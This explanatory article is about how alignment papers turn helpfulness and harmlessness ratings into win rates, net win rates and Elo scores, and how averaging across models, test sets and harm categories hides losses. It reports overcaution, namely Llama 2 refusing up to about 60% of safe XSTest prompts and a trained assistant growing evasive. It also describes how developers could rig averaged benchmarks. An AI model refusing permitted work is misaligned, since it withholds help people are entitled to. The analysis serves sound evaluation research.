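# How single-number helpfulness and harmlessness gains can mislead about alignment progress

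## How do helpfulness and harmlessness become numbers?

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue or answer what a user types. Alignment is the work of making such systems behave as people want them to. Research groups often summarize the effect of a new alignment method in one or two figures, such as answers becoming 68.9% more helpful or 23.8% more harmless. Helpfulness is how well an answer does what the user asked. Harmlessness is how far an answer avoids content or actions that could hurt someone. Neither has a natural unit, as length and temperature do, so researchers need ratings of the answers and a way to convert those ratings into a percentage. The arithmetic is easy, but abstracts usually leave it out, which makes the percentages easy to misread.

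### Two qualities out of three

Helpfulness and harmlessness began as two of three criteria for alignment. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They said they chose these criteria because the three are "simple and memorable" and seem to capture most of what people want from such a system. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for missing details. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely refuses to help build a bomb. They also warned that all three criteria are partly subjective, and that views of what is harmful differ between cultures and situations.

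Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an Anthropic assistant on human preferences. They concentrated on helpfulness and harmlessness because they suspected that techniques other than human feedback would do more for honesty. They collected separate data for the two qualities, which made sense because the aims often conflict. An assistant that refuses every request, for example, is harmless but unhelpful. In one set of conversations, paid online workers asked the assistant for help with any text task and chose the better of two answers at each turn. In the other set, the workers tried to get harmful responses, such as a plan for a bank robbery or a stream of abuse, and chose the more harmful answer. The first round of collection produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness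 comparisons.

Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" meant. A helpfulness figure from this kind of study therefore summarizes what a particular group of raters liked.

### From one prompt to a tally

*OR-Bench* (2024), a set of test questions for chat models, includes an example from OpenAI in which the owner of a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Suppose a laboratory puts this question (the prompt) to the old and new versions of its model to see whether a new training method has improved it. The old version declines to discuss theft, while the new one lists common tricks and the signs that staff can watch for. A rater then sees the question with both answers and picks one. The new answer is clearly more helpful. Harmlessness is harder to judge because a thief could use the list too. A strict rater might prefer the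 refusal, and a relaxed one might call it a tie.

The rater can be a person or a judge model, which is a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the judge receives the prompt, one or more answers and a list of criteria. It may score a single answer from 1 to 10, choose between two answers, or rate an answer against a reference answer supplied by the evaluator. Judge models are attractive because they can work through a large test set without human annotators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as "increasingly central" to how organisations measure and compare AI.

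A judge model follows instructions written in ordinary language, and their wording determines what the resulting figure measures. The 68.9% above comes from *Aligner* (2024), in which Ji, Chen and colleagues built a small model that rewrites other models' answers. They had GPT-4 compare each original answer with its rewrite. In one comparison, they asked which answer was more harmful or toxic and told GPT-4 to consider aggression, discrimination and misinformation. In a separate comparison, they asked which answer was better, told GPT-4 to disregard safety, and warned it about padding. Both times, they allowed a verdict of "equal" but urged GPT-4 to avoid it where possible. Human annotators then checked the verdicts.

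In an earlier version, described in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a judge model a conversation, a principle such as "choose the less harmful response", and two options labelled A and B. They used the probability that the model assigned to each letter as a graded preference, rather than a yes or no. They trained their assistant on these judgements, but used human workers' judgements for the scores they published.

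The evaluator repeats the comparison for every prompt in a test set. Ji and colleagues used 700 prompts from each of two collections of risky questions, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. The shop owner's question would add one win, loss or tie to the tally, and nothing else about the two answers would be counted.

### Three scales for one result

Let W, L and T be the numbers of wins, losses and ties for the new model. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the rater prefers its answer:

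win rate = W / (W + L + T)

The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents, counts a tie as a win for neither side, as in the formula above. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) counts a tie as half a win, which makes the win rate (W + 0.5T) / (W + L + T). A third option is to drop ties. For 100 comparisons with 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, the first rule gives a win rate of 50%, the second 60% and the third 62.5%. The choice matters little when ties are rare, as on one of the benchmarks in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, where only 4 of 168 pairs tied. But a judge that often rates two answers as equally harmless will produce many ties.

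The net win rate subtracts losses from wins:

net win rate = (W − L) / (W + L + T)

In the same example, the net win rate is +20%. It runs from −100% to +100%, and an even match scores zero rather than the 50% it gets under the half-credit rule. The net win rate always equals twice the half-credit win rate minus one, so the two measures differ only in scale.

An Elo score comes from chess. Each model gets a rating, and only the gap between two ratings carries information. If a model leads its opponent by d points, its expected win rate is

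1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Bai, Jones and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign in the exponent, so their difference must be the opponent's score minus the model's. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, and 1 divided by 1.562 is 0.64. The model should therefore win 64 comparisons in 100 and lose 36, which without ties is a net win rate of +28%. The 100-point lead, the 64% win rate and the +28% net win rate look very different but describe the same result.

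| Elo lead | Win rate | Net win rate, no ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 50 | 57% | +14% |
| 100 | 64% | +28% |
| 200 | 76% | +52% |
| 400 | 91% | +82% |

Elo scores improve on the other two scales in one way, by placing many models on one line, including pairs that no rater compared. To do this, they rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how preferences between different pairs are related. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give an example in *Preference learning made easy*. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C about 77.8% of the time, but real raters may not follow this pattern.

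*Aligner* reports an average improvement in helpfulness of 68.9% in its abstract, but the formula in its appendix shows that this figure is a net win rate. In a comparison without ties, it means that the rewritten answer won roughly 845 times in 1,000 and lost 155 times. It doesn't measure how much more helpful the answers became. The figure would have been 100% if every rewrite had been only very slightly better than its original and the judge had noticed each time.

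In the same study, Ji and colleagues report a helpfulness gain of 18.6% when the mid-sized version of Aligner rewrote GPT-4's answers on BeaverTails. On 700 prompts, that is 130 more wins than losses. The same percentage could come from 415 wins and 285 losses, or from 130 wins, no losses and 570 ties.

Papers of this type usually use "X% more helpful" in this sense, but some report the plain win rate, where 50% means no improvement. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) still uses this design. It compares original answers with corrected ones using two judge models, and reports a win rate averaged over six types of harm.

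### Better than what, and harmful how often?

Win rates, net win rates and Elo scores are all relative measures. Zhang and Ranganath formally define a win rate as the probability that the rater prefers the model's answer to the opponent's, averaged over the prompts and over the answers each side tends to produce. The evaluator chooses the prompts and the opponent, so switching to a weaker opponent can raise a model's win rate by thirty points without any change to the model.

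The instructions given to raters also affect the scores. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over one that dodged the question when both were equally harmless. The gap in harmlessness Elo between the assistant trained only for helpfulness and the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness was much smaller than in the earlier Anthropic study. They attributed this mainly to the new instruction, although they had also changed their supplier of workers.

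Absolute measures score a model without comparing it with another. The harmful-response rate is the share of answers that a rater, judging each on its own, finds harmful. Developers often publish the harmless-response rate instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the models in September 2026, gives a harmless-response rate of 94.67% on single harmful requests in seven languages, which is a harmful-response rate of 5.33%. With the standing instructions that the model receives on Anthropic's consumer website, the harmful-response rate drops to 0.47%. These figures depend on the rater's judgement of what counts as harmful. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly, and counted against the model cases such as a response that declined to name a drug dose but went on to describe how to make an injection safer.

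A model can reach a perfect harmful-response rate by refusing everything, so evaluators also measure the over-refusal rate, which is the share of safe prompts the model refuses. The shop owner's question belongs in this test, and the old model in the example fails it. Claude Fable 5.1's rate was 0% without the website's instructions and 0.34% with them. Early results were far worse. *XSTest* (2023), a test with 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, found that one version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate was therefore 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts them.

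Relative and absolute measures of the same quality can move in opposite directions, as they did in *Constitutional AI*. Besides the comparisons, Bai and colleagues used an absolute scale from 0 to 4 to rate how successfully a person had drawn something harmful out of the assistant. They trained a model to predict that rating and applied it to 256 answers for each of 64 prompts. For the assistant trained on both human helpfulness and human harmlessness data, the absolute score showed less harm as training went on, but the harmlessness Elo fell in the later stages. They think this is probably because the assistant became more evasive. Workers had been told to mark evasive answers down, so these answers lost to thoughtful ones in comparisons even though they did no harm.

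### Why one number

Two or more separate scores often don't give a single ranking of models. LMArena, a website where people vote between pairs of answers, gives each model on its public leaderboards one rating. Its program *Arena-Rank* calculates these ratings by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, and reports them with confidence intervals.

Developers face the same need inside a project, because training produces a series of snapshots of a model and they have to decide which one to keep. For some common training methods, Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing by win rate, because a better score on the training objective does not guarantee a better win rate. Developers also use comparisons to monitor progress, which was one reason Bai and colleagues put several versions in front of workers at once in the 2022 assistant project. *Constitutional AI* used 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness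 and 8,135 for harmlessness to place 24 snapshots on the two scales.

There is also a theoretical argument for the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath proved that only the win rate, along with variants that first stretch or squeeze the individual preference probabilities, meets two conditions. With one prompt and one fixed answer from each side, the score must rise with the probability that raters prefer the model's answer. Prompts and answers must also count in proportion to how often they occur. The result concerns evaluations that use only pairwise preferences. A harmful-response rate needs a separate label for each answer, which comparisons between answers do not supply.

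## What disappears when gains are averaged across models and test sets?

A net win rate is already an average over prompts, and alignment papers usually average it again, over test sets and often over models, to get the figure in the abstract. Ji and colleagues printed the result for every model on every test set, so anyone can retrace the second average. They built Aligner in three sizes, with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and had each size rewrite answers from the same 11 models.

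### Two helpfulness figures for one model

In their abstract, Ji and colleagues give Aligner-7B, the mid-sized version, an average helpfulness gain of 68.9%. In their results section they give it 21.9%. Both figures cover all 11 models, but they come from different test sets. The main table of results has four helpfulness columns:

| Test set | What GPT-4 judged | Average net win rate |
|---|---|---|
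| E-Dialogue | Which reply to an emotional message shows more empathy and helps more | 82.5% |
| DialogSum | Which summary of a conversation is more accurate and natural | 55.2% |
| BeaverTails | Which answer to a risky question is better, leaving safety aside | 27.6% |
| HarmfulQA | The same, on other risky questions | 16.1% |

The first two rows average 68.9%, the last two average 21.9%, and all four average 45.3%. The table's layout probably explains the mismatch. It lists E-Dialogue and DialogSum under "Helpful" and BeaverTails and HarmfulQA under "Harmless", although these two also have helpfulness columns.

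Both averages are calculated correctly, but the abstract can easily mislead a reader. It reports 68.9% for helpfulness beside a much smaller figure for harmlessness, which suggests that Aligner improved helpfulness three times as much. The harmlessness figure comes from risky questions, and the helpfulness figure from emotional messages and summaries. On the risky questions, where Ji and colleagues measured both qualities, the gains are 21.9% for helpfulness and 23.8% for harmlessness.

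Which version of Aligner looks best also depends on the test sets. The largest version does better than the mid-sized one on E-Dialogue and DialogSum (72.7% vs. 68.9%), but worse on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA (20.2% vs. 21.9%).

A smaller problem is that the harmlessness figure is inconsistent. Ji and colleagues gave 23.8% in the abstract of their preprint, which matches the mean of the table's two harmlessness column averages, 21.2% and 26.4%. The published abstract has 22.8%, although the results section of that version still has 23.8%. The lower number is probably a typo, which readers can spot only because the paper includes the table.

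### One column, eleven models

A single column of the table still averages over 11 models. These are the helpfulness results on HarmfulQA for all three sizes of Aligner, as net win rates in percent:

| Model whose answers Aligner rewrote | Aligner-2B | Aligner-7B | Aligner-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +12.5 | +16.3 | +25.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | +3.6 | +8.4 | +7.6 |
| Claude 2 | +48.0 | +69.4 | +45.9 |
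| Beaver-7B | +7.8 | +8.9 | +8.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | +22.6 | +38.2 | +3.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | +17.7 | +12.0 | +19.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | +17.1 | +21.9 | +30.9 |
| Vicuna-33B | +26.9 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | +11.3 | −5.7 | +12.6 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | +18.6 | +15.5 | +30.7 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +21.3 | −6.6 | +6.3 |
| Mean | +18.8 | +16.1 | +17.9 |

Aligner-7B's mean gain across eleven models is 16.1 points, and the median is 12.0. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the mean, is 21.9 points, which is larger than the mean itself. Without Claude 2, the mean falls to 10.8.

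Three of the 11 models have negative scores. With 700 prompts and few ties, a score near zero has a standard error of just under 4 points from the choice of prompts, so even −6.6 is within two standard errors of zero. The scores are too close to zero to show that Aligner-7B made these three models less helpful on HarmfulQA, but they give no sign that it made them more helpful.

However, chance cannot explain the whole spread. Llama2-70B-Chat scored +21.3 with the smallest Aligner and −6.6 with the mid-sized one, a drop of almost 28 points, and Vicuna-33B dropped by the same amount. The size of Aligner mattered a great deal for several of the models, but in no consistent direction. The means of the three columns are within three points of each other, so someone who saw only the means would think that size hardly mattered here.

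Answer length may account for part of the pattern. Ji and colleagues report average lengths before and after rewriting. Claude 2 gave by far the shortest answers, and rewriting more than tripled their length. Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-70B-Chat gave the longest or nearly the longest answers, and rewriting cut them by about a quarter. Perhaps Aligner adds useful material to a curt refusal and removes some from a long answer. But it also cut Llama2-13B-Chat's answers by about a quarter, and that model still gained 15.5%.

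The individual cells also bear on Ji and colleagues' explanation that Aligner mainly makes overcautious models more helpful. They illustrate this with a plot of Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness scores before and after Aligner. On risky questions, where caution should matter most, Aligner-7B gave that model a 5.2% gain on BeaverTails and a 6.6% loss on HarmfulQA. The model's large gains were in empathy (95.0%) and summaries (70.1%).

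### Which models does the average describe?

The average gain across these 11 models can't be assumed to hold for language models in general, as a poll result can for a country, because nobody sampled the models from a wider population. Eight of them belong to the Llama family: three versions of Meta's Llama 2, and five models (Alpaca, Beaver and the three Vicunas) that other groups built by further training Llama models. The other three come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Aligner-7B is also a retrained Llama 2. All 11 models date from 2022 or 2023, several generations ago.

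This mix strongly affects the summary scores. On DialogSum, Aligner-7B gained between 6.2% and 10.4% on the three commercial models and between 49.5% and 98.8% on the eight Llama models, averaging 72.9% on the latter. The reported mean of 55.2% combines these two very different groups and depends on how many models are in each. If OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family each counted once, the average would fall to 29.9%. The same change would raise the HarmfulQA helpfulness average from 16.1% to 30.7%, since Claude 2 would then make up a third of it. The right weights depend on which models the reader wants to know about.

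The averages also combine models whose answers Aligner was trained on with models that were new to it. Ji and colleagues trained Aligner on answers from several open models together with corrected versions, and six of those models are among the 11 in the test. On the risky questions, the average harmlessness gain was 29.7% for these six and 16.7% for the other five. Unfamiliarity may not be the cause, because the five include the heavily safety-trained models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which left less to correct. Still, for a well-trained model that Aligner has never seen, 16.7% is a better guess than the overall average of 23.8%. The helpfulness gain was similar in the two groups, at 22.6% and 21.0%, which suggests that it does carry over to new models.

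A reader interested in one particular model may do best to ignore the average. Ji and colleagues compared Aligner-7B with self-critique, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, on four models. The average helpfulness gains over the original answers were nearly identical, at 21.8% for Aligner and 21.1% for self-critique. On GPT-4, however, self-critique produced the larger gain in helpfulness (26.6% against 17.5%), while Aligner produced the larger gain in harmlessness (26.9% against 15.3%). A company using GPT-4 would have had to choose between the two, but it could not have seen this from the helpfulness averages.

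### Better and worse answers cancel out

For most of the cells in these tables, Ji and colleagues give only the net win rate. In a side experiment, they also published the counts of wins, ties and losses. They asked whether a small model with Aligner's help could match a larger model without it, and compared Llama2-7B-Chat, corrected by Aligner-7B, with Llama2-13B-Chat:

| Test set and quality | Better | Equal | Worse | Net win rate |
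|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | 354 | 55 | 290 | +9.2% |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | 119 | 537 | 42 | +11.0% |
| HarmfulQA, helpfulness | 355 | 25 | 319 | +5.1% |
| HarmfulQA, harmlessness | 285 | 357 | 58 | +32.4% |

The first two rows have similar net win rates but very different shares of ties. For helpfulness, the judge almost always saw a difference, and it rated the corrected small model's answer worse than the larger model's on 290 of 699 questions, or about four in ten. For harmlessness, it saw no difference in three quarters of the cases.

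The harmlessness losses also deserve a separate look. On BeaverTails, 42 of 698 answers (6%) were more harmful than the larger model's. On HarmfulQA the share was 8%, despite a net win rate of +32.4%. These counts may overstate the problem, since Ji and colleagues urged the judge to avoid ties and some of the differences may be trivial. A few of the answers may also be dangerous, but a reader would have to see them to know.

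The losses could also be concentrated in one category of harm. The 700 BeaverTails prompts cover 14 categories, or about 50 prompts each if they are evenly spread. Ji and colleagues don't report results by category. If the 42 more harmful answers were divided evenly among all 14, each category would contain three. If they all fell into one, the small model would do worse on most of that category's prompts. The net win rate would be +11.0% in both cases.

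### Averages over kinds of harm

When evaluators report results by category, scores can differ more between categories than between models. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 20 commercial models with a tool from the evaluation start-up Aymara. Contreras wrote ten safety policies, such as a ban on helping with self-harm, and used the tool to generate 25 prompts per policy designed to make a model break it. He removed 24 prompts that the tool's judge model had scored inconsistently, leaving 226. The score is the share of answers that comply with the policy.

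The average over all models and policies was 73.2%. For individual policies, the averages ran from 95.7% for misinformation down to 24.3% for privacy and impersonation:

| Policy | Average score of the 20 models |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% |
| Malicious use | 91.8% |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1% |
| Illegal activities | 84.6% |
| Self-harm | 79.5% |
| Copyright | 76.6% |
| Child and animal abuse | 75.0% |
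| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% |

The lowest score of any model on any policy was 8.7% (2 acceptable answers out of 23), for sexually explicit content. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best overall average, 86.2%, but that figure obscures its score of only 45.5% on privacy and impersonation.

Some of the low scores reflect strict policies. Contreras counts the impersonation of public figures as a clear violation, but notes that developers may see it as satire. A company that agrees with the developers would want to remove that policy from the average, which would then rise to 78.7%. A company whose product writes messages in the name of real people might give the policy half the total weight, and the same answers would then average 51.5%.

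### Choosing the weights and the mean

An unweighted average gives every category equal weight, so whoever draws up the list of categories sets the weights, often without meaning to. If Contreras had treated privacy and impersonation as two policies instead of one, each with the same score, the overall average would have been 68.8% instead of 73.2%.

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, write an overall score as a sum

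w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + w_J Y_J

where Y₁ to Y_J are a model's scores on J tasks and the weights w₁ to w_J add up to one. They recommend trying a range of weights. On a set of image-recognition tasks, they found that a model with a poor overall rank could come first once certain tasks counted for more.

The sizes of the test sets matter too. In their invented example, models A and B each get half the questions right on two tasks, one with 10,000 questions and one with 20,000. On a third task with 200 questions, A gets 100 right and B gets 115. B leads by 2.5 points if the three percentages are averaged, but by 0.05 points if all 30,200 questions are pooled. Averaging by task suits an evaluator who thinks the three skills are equally important, while pooling suits one who thinks every question is. A safety test with a small but grave category needs to be averaged by category, because otherwise that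 category will have little effect on the overall score. However, the score for a small category is also less certain.

Even with the weights fixed, scores can be averaged in several ways. For the ten policy averages above, the arithmetic mean is 73.2% and the median is about 78%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 68.9%. It penalises low scores more heavily than the arithmetic mean does, and a single zero would reduce it to zero. The median, however, would not change if the score for privacy and impersonation fell from 24.3% to zero. This is useful when an extreme score is probably an error, but it can hide the danger that the test was meant to find.

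The geometric mean is useful for averaging ratios because it gives consistent results whichever model is the baseline. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a test of forecasting models, divides each model's error by that of a simple baseline. Suppose a model halves the error on one task and doubles it on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean of 1.25 makes the model look 25% worse than the baseline. If the two swap roles, the baseline looks 25% worse than the model. The geometric mean is 1 either way. The same reasoning would apply if a paper reported the factor by which a method cut the harmful-response rate on each of several models. It doesn't apply to net win rates, which can be zero or negative and then have no useful geometric mean.

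Evaluators can also rank the models on each test set and average the ranks. This avoids adding scores on different scales, but it throws away the distances between models, as Longjohn and colleagues point out, so a one-point lead counts the same as a forty-point lead.

The mean, median and worst score can each rank models differently. In Contreras's table of model results, the ordinary mean puts Claude Haiku 3.5 first and Grok 3 thirteenth, while the median puts Claude Sonnet 4 first. Ranking models by their worst policy score keeps Haiku first but moves Grok 3 up to joint second, with 40.9%. Five of the six models with the highest means have a worst score of 31.8%.

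### How easily can a developer raise the average?

The choice of rule also affects how easily a developer can raise a model's position without improving the model in general. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) study this in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* using social choice theory, which concerns how to combine many votes into one decision. They treat each test set as a voter who ranks the models, so training a model on a test set's questions resembles bribing a voter to move a candidate up. They ask how many test sets a developer must train on to bring the model to the top.

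For the ordinary mean, the answer takes one line of arithmetic. Let m be the number of test sets and Δ the gap between the model's mean and the leader's. The developer lists the test sets by how many points the model could still gain on each, starting with the largest gain G₁. The smallest number of test sets that will do is the smallest k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + G_k ≥ m × Δ

Contreras's results show how small k can be. Amazon's Nova Lite came seventh with a mean of 78.8%, 7.4 points behind the leader. Across ten policies, that gap totals 74 points. Its worst score is 22.7%, so a perfect score on that one policy would add 77.3 points and put it first. The same holds for every model from second to sixth place. A developer could therefore move a model from seventh to first by training on a single policy, without changing its behaviour under the other nine.

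Gordienko and colleagues calculated k for two well-known tests of ability, MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks. They took each model in turn as the one to promote, 22 models in the first case and 4,507 in the second. For the median model, the developer had to train on this many subjects or tasks:

| Rule for combining scores | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
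|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under the arithmetic mean, a jump from 20% to 100% on one task can make up for small deficits on many others. Pairwise majority ranks a model first if it does at least as well as each rival on half or more of the test sets. The mean win rate here is the share of models that a model matches or beats on a test set, averaged over the test sets. It is the hardest to exploit because a large gain on one test set counts only through the rivals it overtakes.

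This resistance comes with drawbacks. A model's mean win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison, which is one reason HELM, a widely used collection of language-model tests, used mean scores instead for a new leaderboard in 2025. Pairwise majority can produce a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. The calculation also assumes that training on a test set produces a perfect score there and does no damage elsewhere, so real developers would often need to train on more test sets than the table shows.

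### Averages and maxima in newer papers

Alignment papers from 2025 and 2026 still use this style of reporting. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes TUSA, a method in which a very small model steers a larger one as it writes. The small model steps in only when it is confident and the word carries real content, whereas in an earlier method, MARA, it checks every word or word fragment. Zhu and colleagues score the answers with the same net win rate that Ji and colleagues used, on five larger models and three sets of safety questions.

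The last row of their table gives average harmlessness gains for TUSA of 4.8%, 3.8% and 9.8% on the three test sets. Each average combines comparisons with three opponents: the larger model on its own, a version trained by another method, and MARA. The abstract measures progress against MARA, but TUSA's answers were more harmful on balance in nine of the 15 comparisons with it, and the average harmlessness score across those 15 was −2.1%. That average in turn combines −7.0% on the three Mistral models with +5.4% on the two Llama models. TUSA may well be safer than MARA for Llama models and less safe for Mistral models, but neither the averages in the table nor the −2.1% would suggest this.

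In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues report that "safety preference" improved by up to 15.6%. That maximum is the overall preference score for one Mistral model on one set of questions. In the same comparison, helpfulness rose by 36.2% and harmlessness fell by 5.5%.

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to Aligner that corrects an answer sentence by sentence instead of all at once, also reports maxima. For Llama2-70B-Chat, the maximum improvement is 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness. Elsewhere in the paper, the maximum for helpfulness is 76.1%. The researchers also found that helpfulness began to decline after a certain number of corrections while harmlessness kept rising, so the two maxima may belong to different settings, and a user might not be able to have both at once.

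*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* leaves the results for each type of harm to supplementary material, which is a reasonable way to save space as long as readers can access it.

An average has a clear advantage over a maximum because it includes the bad results too. The full tables in these papers are more useful than either, because readers need them to recompute the averages for one opponent or one family of models.

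### When is an average evidence of generality?

The usual defence of averaging is that a method that works on 11 models is more impressive than one that works on a single model. A result from one model might depend on a quirk of that model or on luck with the prompts, and averaging reduces the effect of both. Testing on many models also makes sense for a method like Aligner, which is meant to attach to any model.

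The defence is sound, but the evidence for generality is how well the individual results agree. All 22 harmlessness scores for Aligner-7B are positive, as are all 44 for the other two sizes. The smallest of the 22, +2.4% for Llama2-70B-Chat on BeaverTails, is weak evidence alone. Together, the scores are good evidence that Aligner reduces harm on balance across the kinds of model tested. A mean of 23.8% could also have come from large gains on half the models and losses on the rest, which would not have supported that conclusion.

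Agreement across models is stronger evidence when the models differ. Three sizes of Vicuna share most of their training and tend to have the same weaknesses, so testing all three is less informative than running three independent tests. The models should differ in ways that could plausibly change the result, such as developer, size and amount of safety training. The evaluator should also choose them before seeing any results, because choosing afterwards would let them leave out failures.

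Even a method that works in general can vary greatly in how much it helps. The average helpfulness gain on HarmfulQA is 16.1%, with a standard error of 6.6 points if the 11 models count as independent. That standard error describes only the uncertainty about the mean. For someone who wants to attach Aligner-7B to a twelfth model, the standard deviation between models, 21.9 points, is more relevant. With that much variation, neither a gain of 35% nor a small loss would be surprising.

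## What does a win rate leave out?

The gains that Ji and colleagues averaged are net win rates, which count each comparison only as a win, a loss or a tie. They don't record how much better or worse each answer became. They also depend on which model supplied the competing answer and on what the judge tends to reward.

### Small gains and large losses

Suppose a new training method changes a model's answers to 100 prompts, and an evaluator can score every answer in points. Sixty answers improve by 1 point and forty get worse by 10. The win rate is 60% and the net win rate is +20%, which looks like solid progress. But the average change is

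0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4 points

If sixty answers had lost 1 point and forty had gained 10, the average change would have been +3.4, but the win rate would have been only 40%.

The losses outweigh the gains if the average loss is more than W / L times as large as the average gain, where W / L is the ratio of wins to losses. At a win rate of 60% without ties, that ratio is 1.5. When Ji and colleagues compared a small corrected model with a larger one on BeaverTails, the small model had 119 wins and 42 losses for harmlessness, a ratio of about 2.8. If the losses were on average three times as large as the wins, the small model did more harm overall, despite its net win rate of +11.0%. Differences in harm can easily vary that much, since a mild insult and usable instructions for a weapon would each count as one loss.

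Some benchmarks partly account for how much better or worse an answer is. Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions from real users, has a judge model choose among five verdicts, from much better to much worse. Its standard scoring counts a strong preference three times, a slight one once and a tie as half a win, as Yorke (2026) explains in *Behind Aggregate Scores*. If the judge called the sixty gains slight and the forty losses strong, the score would be 60 / (60 + 120), or 33%, and the new method would rightly look like a step backwards. However, no loss counts more than three times, so a disastrous answer lowers the score no more than one that is clearly worse.

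Other benchmarks use the judge's probability that one answer is better than the other. This probability measures the judge's confidence, though it can be mistaken for the size of the difference between the answers. A judge can be almost certain that one answer is better even when it is only very slightly better.

Forecasting researchers can solve the problem more directly because their errors are numerical. Shchur and colleagues acknowledge that a win rate ignores the size of differences, so they also report a skill score, the average percentage by which a model reduces a fixed baseline's error. A model that reduces the error by 5% on six tasks and doubles it on four has a win rate of 60% against the baseline but a skill score of −28%.

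### Which opponent?

Benchmarks that rank many models usually compare each one with a single baseline model, because judging every pair takes far more comparisons. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of baseline matters. They had five judge models compare all 231 pairs of 22 models on each of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. They then used each model in turn as the only baseline and compared the resulting ranking with the one from all pairs.

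With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. Its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking, with 5 of the 231 pairs in the wrong order. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model in the set, with a correlation of 0.818 and 21 pairs in the wrong order. The o3 ranking also agreed least with a ranking from human votes, with a correlation of 0.324, compared with 0.581 for the best baseline. Across the study, the choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

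A very strong baseline is a poor choice because it beats nearly every model. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all 21 other models, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts don't help rank the 21. A very weak baseline is also a poor choice, because it loses to nearly every model.

Alignment papers usually report a win rate against the same model without the new method. This is the right comparison to test whether the method helped that model, but it makes gains hard to compare across papers, because a poor model is easier to beat than a good one.

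Averaging over several opponents makes a score less dependent on any one of them, but then it depends on who else is in the group. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of comparisons. With only these two, A leads by 60% to 40%. Now someone adds model C, which loses to A 60% of the time and to B 90% of the time:

| Model | Win rate against the others | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
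| B | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% |
| C | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% |

B is now in first place, although neither A nor B has changed and A still beats B head to head. Adding a near-copy of C would raise B's mean to 73% and leave A's at 60%. Shchur and colleagues list this as the other main weakness of win rates. Their skill score avoids it by using a fixed baseline.

### Preferences that run in a circle

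In the example above, A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, so the three models at least have a consistent order. Preferences between answers don't always have one. Imagine a judge that looks at accuracy, clarity and caution, and prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
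| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

Suppose a judge compares answers in pairs and prefers whichever is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and caution. Answer A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and caution, and C beats A on clarity and caution. The judge applies the same rule each time, but every answer loses to one of the others, so none is the best of the three. Such preferences are called non-transitive.

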